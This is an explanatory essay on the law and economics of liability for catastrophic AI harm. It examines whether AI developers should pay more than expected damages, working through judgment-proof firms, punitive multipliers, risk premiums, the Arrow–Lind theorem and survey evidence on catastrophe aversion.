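# Liability for catastrophic AI harm: should developers pay more than the expected damages?

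## What does it mean for a penalty to exceed the expected damages?

Liability law mostly works after an injury has happened, when the injured person sues whoever caused it and collects money if the claim succeeds. Artificial intelligence (AI) may strain this arrangement, because the worst accidents that experts warn about would cost more than the responsible company owns. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) mentions the failure of an AI system that controls critical infrastructure, which could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also mentions terrorists who use AI to help build a biological or nuclear weapon, and who would have few assets within a court's reach. The report recommends, among other things, larger penalties for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

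A penalty "larger than the expected damages" could exceed either of two amounts. The first is the expected collectible damages, which include only what a court could award and the liable firm and its insurers could pay. The second is the full expected harm, which also includes harm for which nobody could ever collect. Each is calculated by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the size of its loss and adding the results, so a 10% chance of losing $100,000 has an expected value of $10,000. For a possible catastrophe, the two amounts can differ so much that a penalty many times the expected collectible damages is still less than the full expected harm. Setting a penalty above the full expected harm requires a separate argument.

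### Damages, fines and fault

Tort law covers nearly every civil wrong other than a breach of contract. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives car crashes, a punch in the face, defective products, and medical malpractice as examples. The injured person sues and keeps any award. The award is normally compensatory damages, money meant to restore that person to their position before the injury. In theory, the money should leave the victim indifferent to whether the injury had happened.

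Courts award punitive damages on top of compensatory damages, to punish or deter. Weil explains that American courts allow them only where the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, and the Constitution's due process clause limits their size relative to the compensatory award.

Whether a defendant owes anything depends on the liability rule. Suppose a construction firm's blasting cracks a neighbour's wall. Under negligence, the neighbour must show that the firm failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the neighbour need only show that the blasting cracked the wall, however careful the firm was. Negligence is the usual rule, and American law reserves strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and for injuries from defective products.

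A regulatory fine differs from both kinds of damages. The state collects it, no victim has to sue, and the trigger is usually a broken rule rather than an injury. An inspector can fine a factory for a blocked fire exit even if there has been no fire. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, distinguishes fines from damages by who enforces them. Victims bring private suits, whereas police, safety inspectors and tax auditors look for violators. Because a fine doesn't require an injury, its size need not match anyone's loss, and a legislature could set it at the expected harm from the violation, or well above or below.

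### How much care is worth buying

Economists treat damages largely as a price on risk. They ask how much a firm will spend on precautions if it has to pay for the accidents it causes, and whether that is the amount society would want.

Shavell answers with an example in which an accident causes harm of 100 (say, $100 million) and the firm chooses among three levels of care. The first five columns below are his. The last two apply the same probabilities to a firm that can pay only 50 and to one that must pay 200.

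| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's cost if it pays 50 per accident | Firm's cost if it pays 200 per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 | 23 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 | 22 |

Moderate care is best for society. Moving from none to moderate costs 3 and prevents expected harm of 5, while the next step costs another 3 and prevents only 2. If the firm is strictly liable for the whole 100, its own costs equal the total cost to society at every level of care. The cheapest choice for the firm is then also the best one for society, and nobody has to tell the firm which precautions to take.

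The general version, in Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, takes two lines of algebra. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. Society wants the smallest possible value of *x + p(x)h*. If each further dollar of care reduces the risk by less than the dollar before it, the minimum lies where

−*p′(x)h* = 1,

that is, where one more dollar of precaution saves exactly one dollar of expected harm. A strictly liable firm that pays damages *d* minimises *x + p(x)d* instead. It picks the right *x* when *d* equals *h*, spends too little when *d* is smaller and too much when *d* is larger.

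The table shows both errors. A firm that can pay only 50 takes no care, since doing nothing costs it 7.5 and moderate care would cost it 8. A firm that must pay 200 chooses high care, spending an extra 3 to prevent harm worth 2 and so wasting 1. Because the table has only three levels of care, the firm chooses moderate care for any damages between 60 and 150. If it could adjust its care by small degrees, any change in damages would change how much care it took. Excessive damages can also drive firms out of activities that are worth having even after counting the harm they do.

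The result still holds when the size of the harm is uncertain. As long as the firm pays for whatever harm occurs, its expected payment equals the expected harm. Shavell points out that a cap on damages lowers the expected payment below the expected harm, because the firm no longer pays in full for the largest losses. A firm's limited wealth has the same effect, even if no statute caps damages.

Negligence can produce the same level of care. If a court treats moderate care as the reasonable standard, a firm that meets the standard spends 3 and owes nothing, while a careless firm faces expected damages of 15, so the firm meets the standard. But to set the right standard, the court has to know what each precaution costs and how much risk it removes. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm. This difference matters for a new technology. Weil told AXRP that even the leading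 AI laboratories do not yet know how to build safe systems, and he thinks the main advantage of liability over detailed regulation is that the companies have to work out the precautions themselves.

A negligence rule also leaves victims to bear the expected harm of 10 that remains at moderate care. The product's price doesn't include that cost, so the firm sells more than it would if it paid for all the harm. Economists call the amount it sells the activity level, as distinct from the level of care. For a catastrophic risk, the activity level may well matter more, since the main decision could be whether to release a system this year or at all.

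### Two activities with the same expected harm

Suppose one firm runs a routine activity that causes 1,000 accidents a year, each doing $1 million of harm. Another runs a potentially catastrophic activity that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a single $1 trillion loss and otherwise harms nobody. Each firm's expected harm is $1 billion a year.

The routine firm pays $1 million a thousand times a year and can cover this from revenue, so it bears the full expected harm. Suppose the catastrophic firm and its insurers could together pay $50 billion, which is generous at least for the insurance, since Weil puts the largest existing policies at about $10 billion. With a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of having to pay that amount, their expected payment is $50 million a year. This is 5% of the expected harm, and other people bear the remaining 95%.

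Suppose each firm could buy a safety measure that costs $100 million a year and halves its risk. In either case, the measure would prevent $500 million a year in expected harm. The routine firm would buy it, because it would save $500 million a year in damages. The catastrophic firm would turn it down, because its expected payment would fall only from $50 million to $25 million a year. If liability were its only incentive, the catastrophic firm would spend at most $50 million a year to eliminate the risk, although eliminating it would be worth $1 billion a year to society.

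The qualification "by liability alone" matters because managers have other reasons to avoid disasters. They do not want to cause one, and some disasters would kill them too. Weil grants this about human extinction, but replies that a company's staff still do not feel that risk as strongly as they would if they bore the loss of all eight billion people.

### Four reasons to charge more

There are at least four reasons to charge a firm more than the damages victims can collect: victims may never trace the harm to the firm, the firm may be unable to pay, money may not repair the harm, and society may dislike very large losses more than their expected value reflects.

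When some harm goes untraced, injurers pay in only a fraction *q* of the cases where they should, so their expected payment is *qh*. Dividing the damages by *q* corrects this, because a payment of *h/q* made with probability *q* averages *h*. If courts traced only a quarter of the routine firm's accidents to it, the firm would pay $250 million a year at $1 million per traced accident, and the full $1 billion at $4 million. This is the standard economic case for punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

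This rule is hard to reconcile with the law's requirement of malice or recklessness. On the economic view, a firm that dumps toxic waste at night should pay a multiple of the harm, and so should a firm whose harm is hard to trace through no fault of its own. Calandrillo (2012) therefore finds no deterrence reason to require reprehensible conduct, and warns that huge awards based only on offensive conduct can deter too much. Polinsky and Shavell allow one further use of extra damages, against people who gain satisfaction from malicious acts, but this hardly fits an accident that nobody wanted. The multiplier is also less settled than the simple formula suggests. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) analyses several ways of setting penalties and finds that under some of them the best penalty differs from harm divided by the probability of punishment. In one case it is lower, and in another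 it can be higher or lower.

After a trillion-dollar disaster, the responsible firm's inability to pay would probably be a larger problem than its escaping detection. Investigators would search hard for the cause, though they might still fail to prove which of several AI systems contributed. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes the "disappearing defendant", who escapes detection, from the "judgment proof" defendant, who cannot pay the damages it is liable for. Damages beyond what a firm can pay do nothing to deter it.

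*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard account of how limited assets weaken the effect of liability. A person with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In Shavell's larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets plans a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

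Such a firm also won't readily insure itself against the whole loss. A person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that other people would otherwise bear. By the same reasoning, a full policy for the firm, if one were available, would cost $1 billion a year at a fair price, and $950 million of this would protect its victims rather than the firm or its present insurers.

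Shavell finds that negligence works somewhat better than strict liability here, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing. In the table, a firm with assets of 50 takes no care under strict liability, but under negligence it spends 3 on care to avoid an expected payment of 7.5. Negligence helps little with the catastrophic firm, which would meet the standard of care only if doing so cost less than about $50 million a year.

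Multiplying the damages doesn't help when a firm can't pay them. An award of $20 trillion against the catastrophic firm yields the same $50 billion as an award of $1 trillion. Making the firm face the missing $950 million a year requires collecting it either before the disaster or after smaller accidents that the firm can afford.

Money cannot repair some kinds of harm. No payment restores a dead person to the position they were in before the injury, and American courts do not really try to. Weil notes that awards for a death leave out the value of the victim's life to the victim. Damages can therefore fall short of the harm even when the defendant is rich and pays in full. In an extinction, nobody would survive to sue or be sued. The term "uncompensable harm" covers both harm that money cannot repair and harm that no firm or insurer could pay for. Its value is hard to estimate and may be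 very large. But once estimated, it belongs in *h* like any other harm, and the resulting charge is still the full expected harm.

So untraced harm, inability to pay and irreparable injury all justify charging more than collectible damages, but none justifies charging more than the full expected harm, which in the example is $1 billion a year. (The $1 trillion loss must already include the proper value of any deaths that a court would undervalue.) Diamond (1997), in *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages for Reckless Disregard*, states that any punitive damages lower efficiency if a rational defendant already bears all the social costs of its decision, but that they may raise efficiency if compensatory damages leave it bearing less. The full cost can be slightly more than the injury itself because lawsuits also cost money, and Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Costly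 Litigation and Optimal Damages*, report the argument that the injurer should cover the victim's legal costs too. Those legal costs count as part of the harm, so including them doesn't justify a charge above the harm.

A penalty in this range is not extravagant, though it can easily seem so. If the catastrophic firm were charged ten times its expected collectible damages, it would pay $500 million a year, which is half of the harm it should expect to cause.

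Only society's aversion to large losses can justify a charge above $1 billion. Suppose the public would pay $1 billion a year to eliminate the routine activity's accidents, but $1.4 billion a year (a figure invented for illustration) to eliminate the 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion. The extra $400 million is a collective risk premium, the amount above the expected harm that a society would pay to avoid a risk of very large losses. If such a premium exists, it is a real cost of the activity, and a firm that pays only $1 billion a year pays too little. Otherwise, charging $1.4 billion is the same mistake as making the firm in the table pay 200 for a harm of 100.

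The standard model sets the premium aside by assumption, without ruling it out. Shavell counts society's accident losses at their expected value, and justifies this in a footnote by assuming that the risks are independent and the population is large. Under those conditions, good and bad luck roughly cancel, and the yearly total is close to the average. This is true of the routine activity, with its thousand separate accidents, but not of the catastrophic activity, whose loss comes all at once or not at all and is never near the $1 billion average in any year.

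## Why would a society pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe?

The case for a collective risk premium starts from the fact that a dollar matters more to someone who has lost much. Daniel Bernoulli made the same observation about gains in 1738. *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014) recounts that he thought a thousand ducats meant more to a pauper than to a rich man, and so valued a gamble by the usefulness of its prizes rather than by their average amount. Losses work the same way. A household that loses a tenth of its income may cancel a holiday, while one that loses nine-tenths may go hungry, which is far more than nine times as bad.

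Getting from this fact to a higher charge on a dangerous firm takes four steps:

1. Because each further dollar lost hurts more, people will pay more than the expected loss to remove a small chance of a large one.
2. What a society would pay to be rid of a risk is the sum of what its members would pay.
3. Neither compensating the victims nor sharing the loss more widely can remove the extra cost.
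4. The firm that creates the risk should face everything other people would pay to be rid of it.

Most economists accept that people will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a large loss, and the economic theory of damages assumes that a firm should bear the costs it imposes on others. The main difficulty is whether compensation or risk sharing can eliminate the extra cost.

### How large the premium is

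Economists usually describe how fast the value of an extra dollar rises as a person's consumption falls with a single number, *g*, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When consumption falls by half, an extra dollar becomes 2^*g* times as valuable, or 4 times if *g* is 2 and 16 times if *g* is 4. If *g* is zero, a dollar is always worth the same and only the average loss matters. For simplicity, economists usually hold *g* constant, so losing half of consumption raises the value of a dollar by the same factor for a rich person as for a poor one.

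Set a person's normal consumption at 1, and suppose there is a small probability *p* of losing a fraction *x* of it. With constant *g*, the usefulness (or "utility") of consuming *c* is

*U(c)* = *c*^(1−*g*) / (1−*g*),

with the logarithm of *c* in its place when *g* is exactly 1. The risk lowers the person's expected utility by *p*[*U*(1) − *U*(1−*x*)]. Paying a small certain sum *w* lowers utility by about *w*, because at normal consumption one extra unit of consumption adds one unit of utility. The most the person would pay is the *w* that makes the two reductions equal:

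*w* = *p*[(1−*x*)^(1−*g*) − 1] / (*g*−1).

The expected loss is *px*. Dividing by it gives the ratio of willingness to pay to expected loss:

*w* / *px* = [(1−*x*)^(1−*g*) − 1] / [(*g*−1)*x*].

A ratio of 1 means no premium, and a ratio of 2 means that the person would pay twice the expected loss.

| Share of consumption lost | *g* = 0.3 | *g* = 1.4 | *g* = 2 | *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
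| 10% | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.60 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 1.27 | 4.2 | 10 | 370 |

For small losses the ratio is close to 1 + *gx*/2, so a 1% loss carries almost no premium whatever the value of *g*. For a 90% loss, the choice of *g* changes the ratio by a factor of about 300. If *g* is 1 or more, the ratio grows without limit as *x* approaches 100%, which raises a separate problem about how to price total losses.

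The probability cancels out of the ratio, so rarity alone doesn't justify a larger premium. This holds only when the payment is small. If a person with *g* = 4 faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 90%, the exact ratio is about 229 rather than 370, because the payment would take a fifth of their consumption and they would feel that loss too.

Franzoni (2026) gives a more everyday example in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*. Someone who earns $70,000 has a 1-in-100 chance of losing $50,000, an expected loss of $500. With *g* at 0.3, removing the risk is worth $583 to them, about 17% more. Franzoni considers 0.3 realistic because it fits people's insurance choices, but notes that estimates range from roughly 0.2 to 4.5. The US Office of Management and Budget used 1.4 in its 2023 guidance to regulators. The columns for 2 and 4 describe people who are more averse to risk than that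 guidance assumed, but still within the range of estimates.

### A trillion dollars, shared or concentrated

The catastrophic firm in the earlier example has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, so its full expected harm is $1 billion a year. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so if everyone lost the same percentage of their income, each would lose less than 1%. The world would then pay at most about $1.01 billion a year to eliminate the risk if *g* is 2, and $1.02 billion if *g* is 4. The premium is therefore at most about $10 million or $20 million, far below the $400 million that the earlier example assumed for illustration. For the premium to reach $400 million, the loss would have to take about 29% of the victims' consumption if *g* is 2, or 15% if *g* is 4.

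A worldwide loss can be more harmful than this if people lose equal dollar amounts rather than equal percentages. A trillion dollars divided among eight billion people is $125 each. Someone who lives on $1,000 a year would lose an eighth of their consumption and, if *g* is 2, would pay 14% more than the expected loss to avoid it.

Now suppose the same $1 trillion falls on five million people, perhaps the residents of one large city. Each loses $200,000, which for most people is more than a year's consumption. They could borrow or draw on savings, so it makes more sense to compare the loss with what they expect to consume over the rest of their lives. If that is $1 million each, they lose a fifth of it. If only two million people bear the loss, they each lose half.

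| Who bears the $1 trillion loss | Share lost | Willingness to pay, *g* = 2 | Willingness to pay, *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world, in proportion to income | 1% of a year | $1.01 billion a year | $1.02 billion a year |
| Five million people | 20% of a lifetime | $1.25 billion a year | $1.59 billion a year |
| Two million people | 50% of a lifetime | $2 billion a year | $4.7 billion a year |

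The expected loss is $1 billion a year in every row. Only the depth of the loss for each victim changes.

One way to measure social cost is to add up what individuals would pay to avoid the risk. *Model Uncertainty and the Social Cost of Facing the Nuclear Lottery* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2017) does this for reactor accidents. The method doesn't count any special dislike of many people suffering together, and whether people have such a dislike has to be judged from surveys and government practice. Under this method, the routine firm's thousand separate accidents could carry a larger premium than the catastrophe if each $1 million accident ruined one uninsured family.

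People can insure one another against separate accidents, but not against a catastrophe that hits them all at once. Suppose a million people each have a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of losing half their lifetime consumption. If their accidents are independent, about 1,000 of them will suffer the loss in a typical year, and rarely fewer than 900 or more than 1,100. A fund that costs each of them about 0.05% of lifetime consumption a year can compensate every victim in full. They then have no reason to pay more than the expected loss, apart from the cost of running the fund. But if all million accidents happen together or not at all, the fund would have to replace half of everything its members have using only what they have left, so help would have to come from outside.

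### The Arrow–Lind theorem

If enough outsiders share the loss, the premium a society would pay above the expected loss can disappear. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved a version of this in 1970 for risky public investments. They wrote that when the public bears such risks, "the total cost of risk bearing is insignificant", and that the government should ignore the uncertainty and look only at the expected return (quoted in Gardner 1979, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*).

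Spreading a loss over more people shrinks each person's premium faster than their share of the loss. Suppose a government divides a fixed loss equally among taxpayers. If the number of taxpayers doubles, each one's share halves, but each one's premium falls to about a quarter because it is roughly proportional to the square of the share. The total premium therefore falls by about half. With enough taxpayers, it approaches zero, while the total expected loss stays the same.

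Arrow and Lind stress that their result comes from spreading each risk among many people, not from pooling many investments, so it applies even to a single all-or-nothing gamble. This matters for the catastrophic firm because its losses never average out from year to year as the routine firm's do. Even the risk of a $1 trillion loss can carry almost no premium if enough people share it.

In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, Foldes and Rees explain that the theorem requires the government to collect all of a project's benefits, pay all its costs, and pass the balance to taxpayers. The project's return must also be statistically independent of people's other income, and each person's share must shrink towards zero as the population grows. They consider these conditions far stricter than they first appear, and conclude that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances.

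They give public goods as one exception. Everyone enjoys a public good, such as clean air, in full, so its total benefit grows with the population. Harm can work the same way. If a factory pollutes a city's air, each resident breathes the same dirty air however many neighbours they have, and doubling the population doubles the total harm. Similarly, if a disaster destroys half of each person's consumption worldwide, a larger population doesn't reduce anyone's loss, because nobody is left unaffected to share it. The table's ratios for a 50% loss then apply to the whole world, and people would pay 2 or 4.7 times the expected loss.

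A risk can be correlated with people's other income even when each person's share of it is tiny. Foldes and Rees mention investments in infrastructure and basic industries, whose returns rise and fall with national income. Similarly, a harm can occur when people are already poor. If consumption has fallen by 40% in a depression, losing one more dollar is as bad as losing about $2.80 in normal times if *g* is 2, or about $7.70 if *g* is 4. An accident that tends to happen during a wider breakdown therefore warrants a premium that the same accident in a prosperous year would not.

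A government may also leave the victims to bear the loss. Foldes and Rees point out that some costs and benefits unavoidably go to limited groups, and that Arrow and Lind avoid this problem by assuming the government taxes every gain and compensates every loss. The size of the world's population doesn't help the residents of the ruined city unless someone taxes the rest of the world to help them. Even a government willing to compensate them has to balance its budget, and a disaster that lowers incomes also lowers tax revenue just when the government owes the most compensation.

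### What compensation does to the premium

If money can repair a loss, full compensation leaves victims as well off as if they had not been injured. People who are sure of receiving it therefore bear no risk and would pay nothing extra to avoid the loss. For such losses, the premium above the expected loss applies only to harm that goes uncompensated and to the burden on whoever pays the compensation.

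Only $50 billion of the trillion is collectible from the catastrophic firm. If the victims of a ruined city bore the other $950 billion, that loss would carry a large premium. If the government instead compensated everyone through taxes, in a country with a $30 trillion economy (roughly the size of the American one), the loss would take about 3% of a year's output. The premium on it would fall to about 3% if *g* is 2 and 7% if *g* is 4. So a country that reliably compensates disaster victims has less reason to charge firms a premium than one that doesn't, even though the disaster destroys just as much.

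Where victims can buy private insurance, it also limits how much more than the expected loss they would pay to avoid a risk. Insurers charge more than the expected loss to cover their costs, typically 30% to 40% more according to Franzoni. Nobody needs to pay more than that to escape an insurable risk, however much they dislike it. In Franzoni's example, with a 30% charge, the person who might lose $50,000 insures only $8,969 of it. Eliminating the risk is then worth $577 to them, slightly less than the $583 it is worth without insurance. A person with *g* = 4 who might lose 90% of their consumption would pay hundreds of times the expected loss if they had no alternative, but at most 1.4 times if an insurer offered full cover at a 40% charge. Multipliers such as 10 and 370 therefore apply only to losses that insurers and governments cannot or will not cover.

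Franzoni's main result is that, under negligence, the premium should make the standard of care stricter, while damages for falling short of that standard can stay equal to the harm. A careful firm owes nothing under negligence and victims bear the remaining losses, so courts should count the victims' aversion to risk when they decide how much care is reasonable. In the example, a precaution that costs $550 and removes the risk is not worth taking if the court counts only the expected loss of $500, but it is worth taking if the court includes the premium and values the precaution at $583.

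Under strict liability the firm pays for the harm regardless of fault, and Franzoni finds that damages above full compensation are never the best choice for losses that money can repair. They increase the risk the firm bears. They also create a new risk for victims, since someone who receives $150,000 for a $100,000 loss ends up $50,000 richer if the accident happens than if it doesn't. Victims' aversion to risk can therefore justify raising damages only up to the amount of the harm.

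This conclusion depends on the firm being able to pay. Franzoni's model does not include firms that go bankrupt before fully compensating their victims. When most of the harm will go uncompensated, victims still bear the premium as a cost imposed by the firm. A yearly charge could make the firm bear this cost. But unless the state sets the proceeds aside for victims or is willing to compensate them itself, the charge only deters the firm, and victims still bear the risk of uncompensated harm.

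### When the firm dislikes risk too

Firms and their owners may also be averse to risk, which is a reason to lower damages. A business owner worth $200 million who faces a small chance of a $100 million judgment could lose half of everything. With *g* at 2, the owner would treat that threat like an expected loss twice as large, and so would spend too much on precautions or give up a worthwhile business. Damages of about $67 million would give this owner the same incentive that $100 million gives a company that cares only about its expected loss, but would leave $33 million of the victims' losses uncompensated. Franzoni credits Shavell with the general result: if neither side can insure, the best damages are somewhat below full compensation, because bearing a small part of the loss does little harm to either side.

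Correlated harm makes the firm's position much worse. *Correlated Accidents* (Franzoni, 2016) compares a mouse found in one bottle of a soft drink with the faulty ignition switch in several General Motors car models. The mouse was bad luck for one customer, and the others learned nothing from it about their own bottles. But when a lawyer traced one fatal crash to the switch, thousands of drivers learned that their cars had the same defect, and by the end of 2015 the company faced 4,400 claims.

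His model has one firm and *n* potential victims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their accidents, from 0 if the accidents are independent to 1 if all happen or none do. Under negligence each victim bears only their own loss, so correlation makes no difference to them. Under strict liability the firm bears the total loss, and correlation multiplies the variance of that total by 1 + (*n*−1)*ρ*. Negligence is the better rule if the firm's aversion to a gamble of a given dollar size is greater than the victims' average aversion divided by 1 + (*n*−1)*ρ*. With a million potential victims and *ρ* at 1, strict liability is better only if the firm's aversion is at most a millionth of the victims' average.

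A rich firm is much less averse to a given dollar loss than a person is. If the firm and the victims have the same *g*, their aversion to a gamble of fixed size is inversely proportional to their wealth. With *ρ* at 1, the firm is better able to bear the loss than the victims as a group roughly when it is richer than all of them combined. The firm and its insurers have $50 billion, while five million victims with $1 million each have $5 trillion, so on these figures the victims as a group are better able to bear the loss.

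Nell and Richter (2001), in *The design of liability rules for highly risky activities*, reach a similar view of activities that endanger many people at once, such as environmentally dangerous production or genetic engineering. Strict liability concentrates a mass risk on one party, and where insurance is imperfect they prefer negligence if the firm and its victims have a market relationship. They also argue that capping liability can improve efficiency. Franzoni reports that in the 2003 version of their work, the best level of damages shrinks towards zero as the number of victims grows, if all the accidents happen together, which is almost the reverse of a catastrophe premium.

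There are several reasons not to apply these results directly to catastrophes. Nell and Richter find no clear answer when victims have no market relationship with the firm, as is the case for bystanders to a disaster. Franzoni notes that damages no longer shrink to zero once the firm can buy insurance, even costly insurance. As noted earlier, negligence also requires a standard of care that is hard to set for a new technology, and it does not limit the activity level. Most importantly, a firm's risk aversion matters only for losses it would pay. A firm that causes a catastrophe would not pay the missing $950 billion, so concern about overburdening it does not justify charging it nothing for that part. A fixed annual fee would also avoid the problem, because a payment that is the same every year adds no risk.

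Large companies may not be averse to risk, because their shareholders can own small stakes in many firms and so barely feel one firm's bad luck. *Risk Aversion, Liability Rules, and Safety* (Zivin, Just and Zilberman, 2003) finds that a polluter should bear full liability if it is indifferent to risk and its victim is averse to it. If the polluter is averse to risk and the victim is indifferent, no level of liability is ideal, and the two would need a contract about pollution control. Franzoni doubts that big companies are indifferent to risk, because they spend money to make their profits less volatile. As reasons for this, he mentions the costs of bankruptcy and the pay of managers, who cannot diversify their careers as shareholders diversify their savings.

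### When nobody knows the probability

The calculations so far assume that someone knows the probability of disaster. For a new technology, experts may disagree about it by a factor of a hundred or more. Suppose half of them put the yearly chance at 1 in 10,000 and the other half at 1 in 100, and there is no reason to trust one group more than the other. The average is about 1 in 200, roughly 50 times the lower estimate. A charge based on this average equals the expected harm with the uncertainty included, though it may look like a heavy penalty to the experts who gave the lower estimate.

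An ambiguity premium would add to this. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people often avoid bets whose odds they do not know, even when the average odds are no worse. A person with this attitude might act as if the pessimists had a three-in-four chance of being right. That would raise the person's working probability from 0.505% to about 0.75%, and they would pay almost 50% more to remove the risk, even if they were not averse to gambles with known odds.

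Bizet and Lévêque separate aversion to risk from aversion to ambiguity with a model that Klibanoff and others published in 2005. They first calculate a person's expected utility under each rival estimate of the probabilities, using a utility function that reflects aversion to risk. A second function then gives more weight to the estimates under which the person fares worse, and its curvature reflects aversion to ambiguity. If the second function is a straight line, the person averages the estimates, and any remaining premium comes only from risk aversion. Bizet and Lévêque apply this model to nuclear accidents, where published estimates of the probability differ by up to four orders of magnitude.

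People in experiments are often averse to ambiguity, but that doesn't establish that public policy should be. A person could accept a premium for large losses, because a dollar matters more to someone who has lost much, and still reject one for ambiguity, because not knowing the odds doesn't make the eventual loss any worse. Treating the two as one premium also risks counting the same worry twice, especially if an official has already chosen a pessimistic probability to be safe.

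Another rule, which Momal takes from the British nuclear engineer F. R. Farmer, could also give low probabilities extra weight. Momal's version values a risk at *p*^(1−*a*) times *x* instead of *p* times *x*, with *a* at about one-third. A 1-in-1,000 risk then counts at 10 times its expected loss and a 1-in-a-million risk at 100 times. The multiplier grows as a plant becomes safer, so the rule justifies more safety spending for each remaining dollar of expected loss, which Momal concedes may seem odd. The argument from the rising value of a dollar doesn't support this rule, because it gives equally deep losses the same multiplier whether they are rare or common.

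Disagreement about probabilities does provide one argument for damages above the harm. In *Efficient liability law*, Franzoni considers victims who think an accident is more likely than the firm does. The firm expects to pay rarely, so it thinks a promise of generous damages will cost it little, while the victims value the promise highly. Both sides can therefore prefer damages that exceed the harm. An AI developer may well be much more confident in its system's safety than the public is, but a promise to pay more than the harm is worth little from a firm that could not pay even a twentieth of it.

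### A premium for AI developers

Proposals to make AI developers pay more need not rely on a risk premium. Weil's arguments, described earlier, concern harm that developers escape paying for. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, favours requiring leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks. He worries that developers could not pay for a disaster, that they are racing for market share, and that their founders may be overconfident. He wants insurers to push them towards the level of care that is best for society. He mostly sets aside insurance as a way to satisfy risk aversion, because he regards firms as typically indifferent to risk. That assumption about firms leaves open how risk-averse the public is and whether the social benefit of precaution should include the public's aversion.

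If a society should pay more than the expected loss, the size of the premium would depend on the kind of AI disaster. A failure of critical infrastructure that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would be a small fraction of world output, and a large country could compensate the victims with little extra burden. The premium would therefore be close to zero unless the government left victims to bear their own losses. It would be larger for a disaster that halved consumption everywhere, because no insurer or treasury would be unaffected.

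Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss that the whole world shares, and a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of destroying half of world output, or $50 trillion if output is $100 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year from the smaller disaster and $500 million a year from the larger one. The world would pay about $2 billion a year to remove both risks if *g* is 2, and $3.4 billion if *g* is 4. That is $500 million to $1.9 billion more than the expected harm, and nearly all of this premium comes from the larger disaster.

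The premium therefore depends heavily on the chance of the larger disaster, which is the hardest probability to estimate. If that chance were 1 in a million instead, the premium with *g* at 4 would drop from about $1.9 billion to $200 million. If the developer and its insurers could pay $50 billion, their expected damages would be about $50 million a year, and liability would not cover the other $1.45 billion of expected harm. The premium could be smaller or larger than that gap in dollars, but closing the gap would be the larger proportional increase. Charging the developer for the full expected harm would multiply its expected payment by 30, and adding the premium would then multiply it by a further 1.3 to 2.2.

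## Do people and governments really count one large disaster as worse than many small ones?

The premium calculated so far reflects people's aversion to large losses of money. People often want special caution about disasters for other reasons. Some think that 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents. Others treat a disaster as evidence of further risk, since a meltdown at one reactor may mean that similar reactors are more dangerous than their engineers believed. Economists and regulators call all three attitudes "catastrophe aversion", but evidence for one isn't evidence for the others, and each would justify a different charge.

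Even when the loss is only money, people don't seem to mind it more when others lose too. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, describe an experiment by Friedl and colleagues in which participants would pay significantly more to insure against a loss that struck individuals separately than against one that struck everybody at once. This is compatible with a premium for deep, widespread losses, since a small loss in a laboratory may be easier to bear when others share it.

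### Many deaths at once

Rheinberger and Treich isolate the attitude to deaths by holding the average number constant and asking whether people prefer the deaths bunched together or spread out. The US President and Vice President, for example, travel separately because losing both would do damage to the country that losing either one would not. If each flight has a 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing, the average number of deaths is the same whether they fly together or separately. Separate flights nearly double the chance that at least one of them dies, but cut the chance of losing both from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million.

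A family might reasonably prefer to risk dying together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of four aircraft is defective but not which one. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they split up or not, but if they fly together, nobody is likely to be left grieving for the others.

Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, surveyed 222 people about London's Underground railway. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents. People valued safety on the Underground considerably more highly than safety on the roads, but Jones-Lee and Loomes attribute this entirely to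 control, voluntariness and responsibility rather than to the possibility of a large accident. Responsibility also mattered in two later surveys on rail safety, reported in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010). Respondents valued preventing a death caused by a railway failure more highly than preventing one caused by an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour.

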